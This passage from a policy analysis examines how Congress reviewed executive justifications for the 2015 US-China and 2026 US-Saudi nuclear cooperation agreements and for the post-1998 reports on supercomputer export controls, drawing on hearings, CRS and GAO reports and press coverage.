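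Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican congressman from California, doubted that the agreement would be a good one. At a joint hearing of two subcommittees in July, published in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Reviewing the U.S. China Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015), he recalled officials promising in the 1990s that launching American satellites on Chinese rockets would leak no technology. He thought the launches had led to a major transfer of missile technology. He told the witnesses he believed they were sincere but did not think the system could keep their promises.

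Outsiders could follow the argument about plutonium more easily. The agreement gave China advance consent to reprocess spent fuel from American-supplied reactors, provided that the sites were under IAEA safeguards or eligible for them and the two governments first agreed on procedures. Countryman told Corker that withholding consent would have had no practical effect, because China had its own reprocessing and enrichment plants. In China, as in Russia, the IAEA could inspect only facilities the government had listed.

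The Congressional Research Service thought China was unlikely to turn this plutonium into bombs. China already had an estimated 1.8 metric tons of military plutonium, the reactors on sale were of a type no country had used to make weapons plutonium, and the Pentagon expected China to keep a limited nuclear force. Henry Sokolski, head of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group, submitted a critical brief to the House, *US-China Civilian Nuclear Cooperative (123) Agreement* (2015). It argued that China might want thousands of warheads within the agreement's 30 years if relations with its neighbors worsened, and that it could take a reprocessing plant off the IAEA list at any time. The Service's argument was weaker for the later years of the agreement, because the Pentagon's forecast was based on China's policy in 2015 and the agreement would outlast several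 Chinese and American governments.

Congress had once refused to rely on an assessment statement on this subject. The 1985 agreement contained an unclear clause on reprocessing, which gave the United States a veto according to the assessment statement sent with it. Congress then passed a law requiring the President to certify, before the agreement took effect, that the United States remained free to approve or refuse a request under the clause. President Clinton did so in 1998.

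### The submarine pumps

The most specific military worry concerned the coolant pumps in Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor. In 2007 Westinghouse sold China four AP1000s and agreed to transfer the technology so that Chinese firms could eventually build their own. Curtiss-Wright makes the reactor's sealed coolant pumps and also makes pumps for the reactors in American submarines. According to Sokolski's brief, the sealed design reduces noise that would help an enemy find a submarine.

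Senator Robert Menendez asked Countryman whether China could copy the pumps for its own submarines, and whether its military was trying to divert the technology. Countryman replied that he had discussed his information at the previous night's classified briefing. He thought it would be "wiser" to answer only in that setting, but when Menendez asked whether he meant wiser or necessary, he said necessary. Senator Marco Rubio later asked in writing when the government had first learned of a potential diversion and when it had told Congress. Countryman called diversion a common challenge in trade with China and referred Rubio to the intelligence agencies.

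At the House hearing Countryman again pointed members to a closed briefing where, he said, experts on nuclear propulsion had spoken and officials had explained why the President concluded that the risk was acceptable. The public could therefore see neither the evidence on submarines nor the reasoning. Some of that secrecy was unavoidable, since a full answer might have revealed how American submarines work and what the United States knew about Chinese ones. But the Department could have said in public whether it thought the risk small because the pumps would be of little use to China's navy, because China already had what it needed, or because licensing would stop further transfers. Each of those reasons would have to be checked in a different way. The Congressional Research Service devoted several paragraphs to plutonium but only one to naval reactors, which set out the concern, repeated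 the statement's sentences on military modernization and noted that China would have to promise peaceful use.

The silence also allowed claims that went beyond the public evidence, which supports a serious suspicion of diversion but not a finding. Countryman had told Markey that diverting American technology to the naval program would violate both the old agreement and the new one. Corker then said the witnesses had clearly stated that China was in violation, though they had not said so in open session. In July Matt Salmon, who chaired the House hearing, said that the Senate hearing had seemed to confirm the suspicion. The *US-China Civilian Nuclear Cooperative (123) Agreement* brief answered "No" to the question of whether China was complying, citing Menendez's leading questions, though elsewhere it referred only to suspected diversion. It also mentioned two Naval War College experts who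 thought China still lagged well behind the United States in quieting its submarines.

Senators with access to the secret material evidently learned more. Corker praised the witnesses' openness, "even more so last night", and said three times in his questioning that China would use the technology for its military. According to the brief, State Department officials warned congressional staff in early March that the most restricted version of the statement would be "controversial". This suggests that the classified papers were harsher than the public text, but it doesn't show whether they contradicted its conclusion.

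### Chinese reactors for other countries

China planned to export the CAP1400, a larger reactor based on the AP1000, and members of Congress wanted to know whether China would need American permission. Westinghouse's contract allowed such exports to any country except the United States and Japan, subject to US export control law. The new agreement barred China from passing on American technology without consent.

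Gerald Connolly, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, asked Frank Klotz, the Energy Department's under secretary for nuclear security, what would happen if the Chinese changed the design significantly. Klotz said the United States had told its Chinese counterparts that any American technology in the CAP1400 required consent, but that officials would decide case by case how much modification would free a design from that rule. Connolly replied that a Chinese lawyer would see "a big hole" in that answer. Sokolski wrote in his brief that the government had no official definition of a reactor of American design and left the matter largely to the companies, which had an interest in closing the sale. This weakness was in the agreement's wording, so the Department could have analyzed it fully in an unclassified document.

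### Influence, sales and the critics' reply

The administration's strongest reason for accepting these risks was that refusing the agreement would not remove them. Countryman and Klotz argued that China would buy reactors from France, Russia, Japan or South Korea instead, and the United States would lose its insight into the Chinese program and its chance to improve Chinese practice. They cited new terms, such as a right to suspend cooperation if China broke the rules, joint training for companies, and an annual review of the technologies and recipients eligible for transfers. They also cited a training center, opened in 2014 with American help, that had taught more than 200 Chinese customs officers to detect smuggled nuclear material.

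Money was also a factor. More than a third of the world's reactors under construction were in China. Westinghouse valued the next six at $25 billion, of which American exports might make up $2.5 billion.

Sokolski's brief disputed the commercial case. It argued that Westinghouse's profits would go to its Japanese and Kazakh shareholders, that France's reactor builder was in financial trouble, that Japanese and South Korean designs depended on American technology, and that China had strategic reasons not to rely on Russia. The claim about Russia is doubtful, since Countryman's written answers mention two enrichment plants that Russia had built in China. The brief made a stronger argument when it said that most skeptics in Congress wanted conditions rather than a rejection, so the losses from ending all nuclear trade were irrelevant.

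The administration's own account of its past dealings with China supports the critics on influence. Countryman told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations that China had ended its nuclear cooperation with Iran, curbed some cooperation with Pakistan and published its first export control lists in the 1990s. It had made those commitments before any American exports went ahead, because of the standards Congress had asked the President to certify. That is evidence for making trade conditional. In the new negotiations, however, the United States had not pressed China over sales to Iran and North Korea, though Countryman said he had raised them constantly elsewhere. When Menendez suggested a new certification that China was cooperating fully against missile sales, Countryman replied that an absolute standard would not be useful and that he could certify only "an improving trend".

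The United States had less to withhold in 2015 than in the 1990s. According to the brief, Westinghouse had handed over 75,000 technical documents as part of the 2007 sale. American prosecutors had also charged five members of the Chinese military with hacking that Markey said took AP1000 information. Klotz confirmed to Rubio in writing that the Energy Department could keep authorizing transfers of blueprints and advice under separate rules even if the agreement lapsed. Rejecting the agreement would have stopped sales of reactors and their major components, but not necessarily the transfer of knowledge that worried people most. An assessment made when the agreement was up for renewal came too late to affect much of that knowledge.

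### After the review

Corker had talked of attaching conditions to the agreement. Joe Wilson and Brendan Boyle introduced a House resolution to approve it, and Rubio and Tom Cotton introduced a Senate resolution against it on July 15. Congress had passed neither when the review period ended on July 31. The published text, the U.S. Department of State's *Atomic energy* (2015), is catalogued under treaty number 15-1029, which suggests that the agreement entered into force on October 29.

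Meanwhile, the House Armed Services Committee put a clause in its 2016 defense bill to restrict individual exports. It would have required the Chief of Naval Operations and the Director of National Intelligence to assess the military implications of any nuclear technology export to a country with a nuclear navy before the Energy Department could approve it. The State Department had identified the general risk when it wrote about civil-military integration and close scrutiny of end users, but the clause specified who would do the scrutinizing and when. Sokolski's brief called for Congress to require regular intelligence assessments of China's future military nuclear needs and of how American civilian technology might serve them. The brief argued that if the government had made such assessments since the first agreement, it would probably have had stronger protections in place before the suspected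 diversion of the pumps.

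## The Saudi statement of 2026

Saudi Arabia, unlike Russia and China, has no nuclear weapons. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, told CBS in March 2018 that the kingdom did not want a bomb but would follow suit "as soon as possible" if Iran developed one. In 2026 the State Department therefore had to judge whether American help could bring the kingdom closer to a weapon. The agreement made that judgment harder because it does not require the Additional Protocol, the wider inspection agreement with the IAEA that earlier administrations had demanded from Riyadh, and because it could lead to uranium enrichment on Saudi soil.

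### The report that had to come first

Section 1264 of the defense act for fiscal 2020 bars the President from submitting an assessment statement for a country that has not signed and implemented an Additional Protocol. Because the review depends on the statement, the bar in effect stops the agreement itself, as Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, pointed out. The President can lift the bar by sending the relevant committees a report, whether or not Congress accepts the reasons in it. According to the Arms Control Association, the report must describe how the agreement would advance US security and defense interests and "not contribute to the proliferation of nuclear weapons". It must reach Congress 90 days before the statement, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows*.

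The committees received the report on Saudi Arabia around November 24, 2025. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, the administration argued in the report that there would be enough verification because American companies would be at the core of the Saudi program and a special safeguards agreement would cover the places where sensitive cooperation took place (FDD, 2026). Reuters, which saw a copy, reported in February the Arms Control Association's view that the administration had not carefully considered the proliferation risks (carried by Al-Monitor, 2026).

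The waiting period had little practical effect. It ended on February 22, as Middle East Eye noted, six months before the agreement went to Congress. More importantly, the report came too late to influence the terms. On November 18, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, the two governments had signed a joint declaration that their negotiations were complete (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Section 1264 ties the report to the submission of the statement, so a President can settle an agreement first and justify it afterwards. Still, lawmakers learned from the report, nine months before the formal review, that the Additional Protocol would be missing.

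Congress had reason to want such information sooner. The talks lasted more than a decade, and for most of that time the law required the President to keep the foreign affairs committees informed. GAO found in its 2020 report on the negotiations (GAO-20-343) that Congress had learned little about them. GAO charted the US-Saudi contacts at which officials had "or may have" discussed nuclear cooperation, which suggests that GAO could not always establish whether the subject had come up.

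### From the signing to the Senate vote

President Trump approved the agreement on July 16, 2026, finding that it would not pose an unreasonable risk. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it on July 20 and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, on July 22, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which has read the documents the administration sent to Congress. Trump announced the agreement the same day the prince signed it.

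The next day the President announced two conditions. He wrote that the agreement was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognized Israel. He also wrote that "there will be no enrichment of material", as the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal* reported. The agreement itself does not mention the Accords, and it sets out steps by which enrichment could begin. The administration still sent it to Congress as originally drafted. The State Department's statement covers the written terms, so the President was publicly defending a stricter agreement than the one his officials had assessed.

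Trump sent the Saudi nuclear agreement to Congress on August 24. His letter to the Speaker of the House has that date, Reuters reported the next day that he had sent the agreement (Gardner, *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress*, 2026), and the Congressional Record noted the documents' arrival on August 27. The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) mistakenly gives July 24 as the date Congress received it. The House printed the agreement as House Document 119-191.

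House Democrats announced a resolution of disapproval on September 17 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced one in the Senate on October 15 (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*). On December 1 the two senators said they expected a vote late that week or early the next. The Jerusalem Post reported that the vote was expected before December 13 (*Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13*).

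The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that the resolution was unlikely to win a majority in both houses, which Trump's party controls until January. The sponsors wanted members to go on record. Ninety calendar days from August 24 would have ended on November 22, but the review period excludes long recesses. On December 3, AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force later that month.

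The timing matters because the Democrats won both houses in the November elections. If the 90-day review did not finish before the current Congress ended, the administration would have to resubmit the agreement to the next one, which might like it less, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) observed in July. The Bulletin predicted that the Saudis would wait out Trump's demand about Israel, confident that his officials would want to complete the 90 days. The approaching end of the Congress therefore weakened the President's bargaining position with the Saudis, whereas in 2008 it had hurried the reviewers of the Russia agreement.

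Congress added little to the public record. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), published on November 30, criticized the lack of public hearings. Hearings in 2015 produced some of the most useful evidence about China. Without a Saudi equivalent, the public has had to rely much more on the written statement.

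### The crown prince's remarks

The unclassified statement goes through the nine criteria and discusses Saudi intentions. The State Department acknowledged that the crown prince had made "concerning public statements" about matching any Iranian nuclear weapon, but pointed to Saudi Arabia's repeated commitments to peaceful use and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It also described the agreement as containing "strong nonproliferation terms".

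The Arms Control Association objects that the Department gave no good reason to find the commitments more credible than the threats. The threats are hard to dismiss as a slip because more than one senior official has made them. Foreign Minister Adel al-Jubeir repeated the threat to CNN in June 2018, and Prince Faisal bin Farhan, a later foreign minister, said in 2022 that "all bets are off" if Iran gets an operational weapon.

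In its comparison, the Department also overlooks that the crown prince's threat was conditional. Saudi Arabia can sincerely keep its NPT commitments today and abandon them on the day Iran tests a bomb, so its present assurances cannot rule out a later weapons program. A more useful analysis would assess how long Saudi Arabia would need to build a weapon after deciding to, how much the agreement could shorten that time, and whether the United States could notice and respond in the time that remained.

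Congress may have seen a harsher judgment than the one in the public statement. The Association's sources include a Washington Post article of September 25, which reports that US intelligence assesses that the Saudis have not ruled out developing nuclear weapons. This is compatible with the public statement, but it gives more weight to the threat, which the statement balances against diplomatic assurances.

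The Department disclosed other awkward facts. It recorded that Saudi Arabia had denied reports of working with China on a plant to turn uranium ore into yellowcake, the concentrate from which enrichment eventually starts. It also noted that Saudi Arabia had declined to comment on reports of "an undeclared nuclear site" near al Uyaynah. And it stated plainly that the kingdom lacks comprehensive regulations on exports and dual-use goods. (The intelligence director's addendum should give Congress more detail on this.)

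The Association found no evidence that Saudi Arabia had broken its NPT obligations, but the kingdom had been slow to accept ordinary inspections. For years it used a reduced form of safeguards meant for states with little or no nuclear material, even after an Argentine company had started building a research reactor for it. It negotiated fuller arrangements only in 2024.

### Inspections at covered sites

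The administration's main answer to the missing protocol is a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out. The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve the agreement, and it must be in force, before any joint nuclear work can start.

The added inspections apply to "covered sites", the places where American and Saudi organizations work together. All conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing and related research under the nuclear agreement must happen at these sites. Saudi Arabia must list the sites, describe each building and its contents, report relevant imports from the United States, and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. This information is due within 180 days and must be updated yearly. Inspectors can enter a covered site on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already at the site.

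This goes beyond the safeguards Saudi Arabia has already accepted under the NPT. But it leaves out much of what the Additional Protocol covers, according to the Arms Control Association's reading of the text.

| What inspectors may need to see | Bilateral safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Sites of US-Saudi nuclear work | Short-notice access | Short-notice access |
| Centrifuge research without nuclear material, away from those sites | No access | Access |
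| Uranium mines and mills run by Saudi Arabia alone | No access | Access |
| Undeclared sites | No right of access; the parties consult the IAEA if a question remains | Access to resolve questions |
| Environmental samples | At specific locations | Also across wide areas |

States negotiated the Additional Protocol in the 1990s because ordinary safeguards had failed to reveal secret weapons work in Iraq and North Korea. The IAEA had been checking that declared material stayed where it belonged, but a government that wanted a bomb could work elsewhere. The State Department describes the bilateral agreement as giving "added confidence" against the diversion of material. That description is fair, but diversion is an easier problem than secret work at undeclared sites. The bilateral agreement would apparently not entitle inspectors to visit the reported site near al Uyaynah.

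One defense of this arrangement depends on how broadly the Department reads "assistance" in the statute's test of adequate controls. If the word covers only American uranium and equipment, controls at covered sites may be enough, because that is where the uranium and equipment will be. But assistance can also take the form of knowledge. If Saudi engineers learned something about centrifuges from American colleagues and used it at a secret plant with Saudi uranium, American help would have contributed to the plant, even though it contained no American material and lay outside the covered sites.

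Precedent is against the administration. In September, FDD counted US nuclear agreements with 51 countries that have an Additional Protocol in force and only two that do not. The Association points to Argentina and Brazil as earlier exceptions, and the two already had a joint system for accounting for each other's nuclear material.

But the law does not require the protocol for a 123 agreement, and Riyadh had refused it for years. If Riyadh would never have accepted the protocol, rejecting the deal would have left inspectors with less access than the bilateral agreement provides. Critics reply that a deal without enrichment would have needed less inspection. As a senator, Marco Rubio wrote a bill with Markey to require both the protocol and a Saudi promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. As Secretary of State, he heads the department that wrote the statement. The Association judges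 that the statement does not adequately explain why Saudi Arabia rejects the protocol.

### The enrichment study

The agreement does not approve enrichment, but uranium that falls under it "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study, which begins when the agreement takes effect. The study will consider the commercial case, the technologies Saudi Arabia might use, the proliferation risk and whether the IAEA could apply safeguards. Any plant using American technology could enrich up to 5 percent uranium-235, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. The two governments could raise the limit to 20 percent after a second study.

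The higher limit matters more than it may appear to, because a country with a stock of 20 percent uranium has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. In natural uranium, about 7 atoms in every 1,000 are uranium-235, and enrichment removes the others. If none of the 7 is lost, reaching 5 percent means removing about 860 of the other atoms, reaching 20 percent means removing about 965, and reaching 90 percent, which is weapons-grade, means removing about 992.

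According to press reports, the United States might build and run the plant as a "black box", keeping Saudi staff away from the centrifuges. The Association doubts this would work. Information could leak during the study, through the Saudi nuclear regulator, or through the declarations Saudi Arabia must make to the IAEA. The kingdom could also seize the plant if relations broke down. War is another danger. Reuters reported that attacks on Saudi infrastructure by Yemen's Houthis had added to worries about protecting nuclear sites. The Association says the United States has never given enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even in a black box.

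The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) argued that nothing in the submitted documents explains how the agreement reduces the risk of supporting enrichment under weaker inspections. The administration can reply that the study will examine this question. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, also noted that an eventual decision to go ahead would probably begin a long process with further requirements and restrictions.

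As it did with China, the State Department left the hardest judgment for later. That is reasonable when nobody yet knows which technology the plant would use or who would run it. But Congress is reviewing the agreement now, without a public account of who will conduct the study or what result would rule out enrichment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonproliferation group, asked how the study would weigh proliferation risks and regional stability, and how the governments would reach a final decision. The Department could have answered both questions in its statement without knowing the outcome.

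### Keeping Russia and China out

Supporters argue that Saudi Arabia was going to buy reactors from someone. An expert quoted by the Atlantic Council, another Washington research group, said the only question was whether the kingdom would work with the United States and its allies or turn to Russia or China. In this view, American involvement ensures cooperation on nonproliferation and gives Washington lasting influence. The administration had made a version of this argument in its November 2025 report.

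The threat of competition is real. Saudi Arabia has sought bids for its first two large reactors from Russia's Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, and French and South Korean companies. The Chinese company has also helped it explore for uranium. According to Reuters, the new agreement calls for AP1000 reactors, a project worth tens of billions of dollars that would benefit Westinghouse.

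But the influence depends on American companies winning the work. Saudi Arabia agreed to use "qualified suppliers", a category that can include any company both governments accept in writing. The Association cites reporting that a secret side letter lets the kingdom choose foreign firms if they offer better terms, and it expects American reactors to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. The Bush administration also promised reactor sales when it negotiated with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since that deal was completed in 2008.

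Competition with Russia and China may be a good reason to sell reactors to Saudi Arabia, but it does little to justify helping the kingdom enrich uranium. Neither country has supplied the Saudis with enrichment technology, although both already cooperate with them. Rosatom prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, so it would lose business if a customer made its own fuel. Both countries also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines since 2011 have required an Additional Protocol, or comparable regional safeguards worked out with the IAEA, before a member transfers enrichment technology. The guidelines are not binding, but the United States pushed for them.

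### Iran and the neighbors

Critics also fault the Department for leaving out the agreement's effects on other countries. They are right that the unclassified statement, as the Arms Control Association reports, does not address the impact of departing from the suppliers' guidelines, even though other exporters might now make similar exceptions for their own partners.

The evidence for an omission on Iran and the region is less direct. The Department mentions Iran when it discusses the crown prince's threat. But the Association and the Carnegie Endowment both list Iran's reaction among the questions Congress should ask the administration, which suggests that the published documents do not answer it. The Department may still have met its legal duty, since the statute does not require it to cover the subject.

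In the Saudi case, however, Iran policy directly affects whether the controls are adequate. Trump has suggested that he wants Iran to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years, and Iran has long refused restrictions that other countries without nuclear weapons do not face. If Saudi Arabia can have enrichment technology without an Additional Protocol, Iran has a stronger argument for refusing both the suspension and the protocol. If negotiations failed, Iran could end up closer to a bomb, and the crown prince has said that Saudi Arabia would build one if Iran did. An author could explain these steps in a page and say how likely each one seemed.

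The Association's argument may well be weak, because Iran's decisions after the American and Israeli strikes depend on much more than the Saudi agreement, and the Association predicts how Iran will bargain without citing evidence from the talks. These weaknesses would also have been worth recording in the statement.

The effect on other partners is easier to trace because some of it is in legal texts. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment in 2009, but its agreement allows a revision if a neighbor gets more permissive terms from the United States. Carnegie warned that others might ask for similar treatment, but noted that Washington had already shown openness to enrichment by South Korea. The pressure on American policy therefore predates the Saudi deal. Pakistan's defense minister has said that his country's nuclear program "will be made available" to Saudi Arabia if needed, according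 to the Associated Press in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*. A regional assessment would have to consider whether this offer makes a Saudi enrichment program less dangerous or adds a second route to a weapon.

### Published and withheld

The public can read the agreement, the bilateral safeguards agreement, the unclassified statement and the memorandum in which Rubio and Wright recommended approval, which is enough to test many of the administration's claims. Outsiders could compare the inspection terms with the Additional Protocol line by line and see that Trump's promise of no enrichment was not in the text.

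The classified annex and two side letters on carrying out the agreement remain secret, although Congress has received them. One letter reportedly covers the preference for American suppliers. The Association thinks the letters probably also contain details about enrichment, including the black-box plan and ten-year waiting period reported in the press. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could develop enrichment itself or with another supplier after ten years. A plant built that way would presumably fall outside the bilateral safeguards.

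If that report is accurate, the public text is misleading about the choice at the end of the study. A negative finding would delay Saudi enrichment, and the later program might have weaker inspections than an American plant. Members of Congress can check this, but the public cannot check it or tell whether the Department considered the letters when it described the agreement's terms favorably.

The reasons for secrecy differ from those in the submarine pump case, because Saudi Arabia already knows what the side letters contain. Withholding them might still protect commercial terms, or keep Iran and the Emirates from learning exactly what Riyadh obtained. But hiding that from Iran and the Emirates would also hide it from the public, which needs it to judge how those countries will react. The administration could have published the terms on enrichment and kept the commercial details secret.

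### Approval, rejection or conditions

The administration has defended the deal mostly on legal and commercial grounds. In May a State Department spokesperson said the draft contained all the legally required terms, according to The Star's *US nuclear power pact with Saudi Arabia lacks strict guardrails, letter says* (2026). The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promised a partnership worth billions of dollars over several decades. An administration memo described in WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* stressed that the United States does not support a Saudi weapons program and that the agreement covers only peaceful uses. When asked about an arms race shortly before the expected Senate vote, a White House official cited Trump's statement that the deal was for civilian purposes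 and pointed to its benefits for American industry.

None of this meets the critics' main objection, which concerns what Saudi Arabia might do later with the skills and plants it acquires.

Robert Einhorn of the Brookings Institution took a middle position in October. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) argues for letting the agreement proceed while limiting the danger. An earlier Brookings paper from the Biden presidency, *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*, started from the same position, that a civil partnership could bring both countries important benefits provided it did not increase the risk of proliferation. At that time Saudi Arabia wanted nuclear cooperation in return for normal relations with Israel. The 2026 agreement provides the cooperation without requiring Saudi Arabia to normalize relations with Israel.

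The best reason for a middle course is that enrichment, the most dangerous step, has not begun. Approval would leave time to restrict it, while rejection would also block the reactors and the added inspections. Congress could attach conditions to a resolution of approval, such as requiring the Additional Protocol before any exports, or pass a separate law, as it did for the 1985 agreement with China. But Trump could veto any such law. The incoming Democratic majorities could still use hearings and budgets to slow the work, as AGSI expects, and Merkley and Markey have promised to keep seeking restrictions.

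If the agreement takes effect in December 2026, the two-year study would end around December 2028, a month before the next president takes office. The next administration may then have to make the written decision on enrichment, though it will not have negotiated the agreement or written the statement on it.

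## Written justifications for computer exports after 1998

Congress has also required written assessments for computer exports. The defense act for fiscal 1998 required the President to report before raising the performance level above which companies had to notify the government of computer sales to China, Russia and other sensitive countries. Congress specified the questions for these reports more precisely than it had for nuclear agreements. GAO reviewed six reports between 1999 and 2006 and found that none fully met the law's requirements.

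### What each report had to cover

In 1996 the Clinton administration began letting companies sell more powerful computers to civilian buyers in Russia and China without a license. GAO (1998) noted that the law did not require the President to study whether foreign suppliers offered similar machines before he relaxed such controls. Congress passed an act tightening the controls after reports that Moscow and Beijing had evaded the remaining ones and acquired American supercomputers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). Russia reportedly installed 16 IBM computers at the site where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb, and a Sun Microsystems machine reportedly turned up at a Chinese military research institute (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). Clinton had twice threatened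 a veto, but he signed the act on November 18, 1997.

The act covered about 50 countries that the government called "tier 3", including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. A company planning to ship a computer rated above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) to one of them had to notify the Commerce Department. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and at first ACDA, had ten days to object. If any objected, the company needed a license.

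The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS level only after sending a report to four congressional committees and waiting 180 days, which Congress cut to 60 in October 2000. Section 1211 of the act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, required the report to address at least how far other countries could supply computers between the old and new levels, and "all potential uses of military significance" for computers at the new level. It also had to assess how those uses would affect US national security. The report had to be unclassified, with a classified supplement if necessary.

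The last of these questions required the President to consider what would happen if a buyer did use the computers for military purposes. The Atomic Energy Act does not require this of a nuclear assessment statement, which need only explain why the controls should prevent military use. But section 1211 gave Congress no special procedure for blocking an increase.

The waiting period applied only to the notification level. The President could immediately raise the separate licensing level, above which a company always needed a license. In August 2000 he raised the licensing level for tier 3 to 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect. The notification level did not reach 28,000 until February 26, 2001, according to the Bureau of Export Administration (2000), as BIS was then called.

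### What MTOPS measured and why clusters mattered

MTOPS was a theoretical score that depended heavily on the clock rate of a computer's processor. It left out how quickly the machine retrieved data from memory and moved it between components, which also determines how fast a program runs. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reports that a group of officials, industry representatives and academics found in 1997 that the performance of real systems could differ from the score by a factor of two.

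Ordinary computers also caught up with the limits quickly. Westin's Senate testimony, *Export Controls* (2001), put the score of a personal computer with a 1.13-gigahertz Pentium III processor at 2,637 MTOPS. Less than four years earlier, Congress had set 2,000 MTOPS as the level at which a sale to China needed advance notice.

Clusters were harder to deal with than faster processors. A cluster is a group of separate computers linked to work on one problem. Because the rules applied to individual machines, a buyer could import many computers below the limit without a license and connect them. By 2000, engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new licensing level.

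But a cluster could not fully replace a single large machine. Officials at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. Some problems are also hard to divide among separate machines. Defense Department officials still disagreed in 2002 about whether clusters had made the controls ineffective. Clusters were an obvious subject for the President's reports because the value of controlling large machines depended on how well a buyer could manage without them.

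### GAO's reviews of the first reports

The table shows the licensing level that accompanied each report and GAO's view of how well the report covered the three required subjects.

| Report | New licensing level for tier 3 | Supply from other countries | Military uses | Effect on US security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (civilian buyers) | Addressed | Addressed in general terms | Not assessed |
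| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS (civilian buyers) | Omitted what clusters could reach | Selected uses | Not assessed |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Omitted what clusters could reach | 22 of 172 known uses | Not assessed |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Addressed | Selected uses | Not assessed |
| December 2001 | 190,000 MTOPS | Relied on a wrong forecast | Little analysis | Not assessed |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) | Poorly documented | Selected uses | Not assessed |

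In 1999 the administration replaced the security assessment with an economic argument. It wrote that the United States needed a strong computer industry to keep its technological lead, and that strict controls would hurt the industry. The Defense and Commerce Departments defended this by saying that the military's reliance on the industry was the most serious security issue. In its *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), GAO agreed that the industry's health mattered, but said Congress had asked about foreign military use. It added that tier 3 countries had bought only 6 percent of American high-performance computer exports between January 1996 and September 1997, which weakened the economic argument.

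The administration's main claim was that computers below the new levels were so widely available that nobody could control them. GAO could not test this because officials had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The Defense Department expected manufacturers to produce systems with four or eight processors in the millions. But the department had used an industry study that forecast sales of about 550,000 four-processor systems in 2000 and fewer than 200,000 with eight. GAO asked the Commerce Department to define the terms. Commerce replied that the terms required judgment and that it would explore whether defining them would be useful.

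For the 2000 reports, officials took their material on military uses from a 1998 study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments. The Defense agency responsible for that part told GAO that it lacked the resources for its own review. The agency used three of the study's ten categories of applications. The researchers had also asked the national security agencies which countries could make productive use of powerful computers, and for what, but had received few answers. The administration nevertheless told Congress that most of these countries were unlikely to put the computers to military use.

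The government had not collected the intelligence needed to answer the third question. GAO had recommended in 1998 that the Defense Department do the underlying work, but the department still had not done it two years later. This problem differed from the short deadlines that GAO later found in the nuclear reviews, because a few more weeks of drafting would have made little difference.

The January 2001 report dealt with clusters more directly, because the administration based the 85,000 level on the performance it expected clusters to reach by the end of the year. But Westin, a managing director at GAO, testified that the report omitted the fact that computers up to that level could run all but four of the 194 military applications in the 1998 study. The higher licensing level also took effect immediately, almost a year before the Defense Department expected foreign clusters to match it.

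### The 2002 increase

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the next increase in the tier 3 threshold, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. President Bush sent Congress the justification on December 28, 2001, and announced the increase in January 2002. The new threshold was approximately the score of a server with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which the administration predicted would be widely available in early 2002.

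Defense officials told GAO that the prediction came from computer industry representatives, who had said that such servers would flood the market and that foreign competitors would capture it if the threshold stayed where it was. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report and found that only one, Unisys, was producing the server in May 2002. The others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to produce it. A market research firm recorded no shipments in the first quarter of 2002. GAO noted in a footnote that the request for a higher threshold had come from an industry coalition co-chaired by Unisys's director of government affairs.

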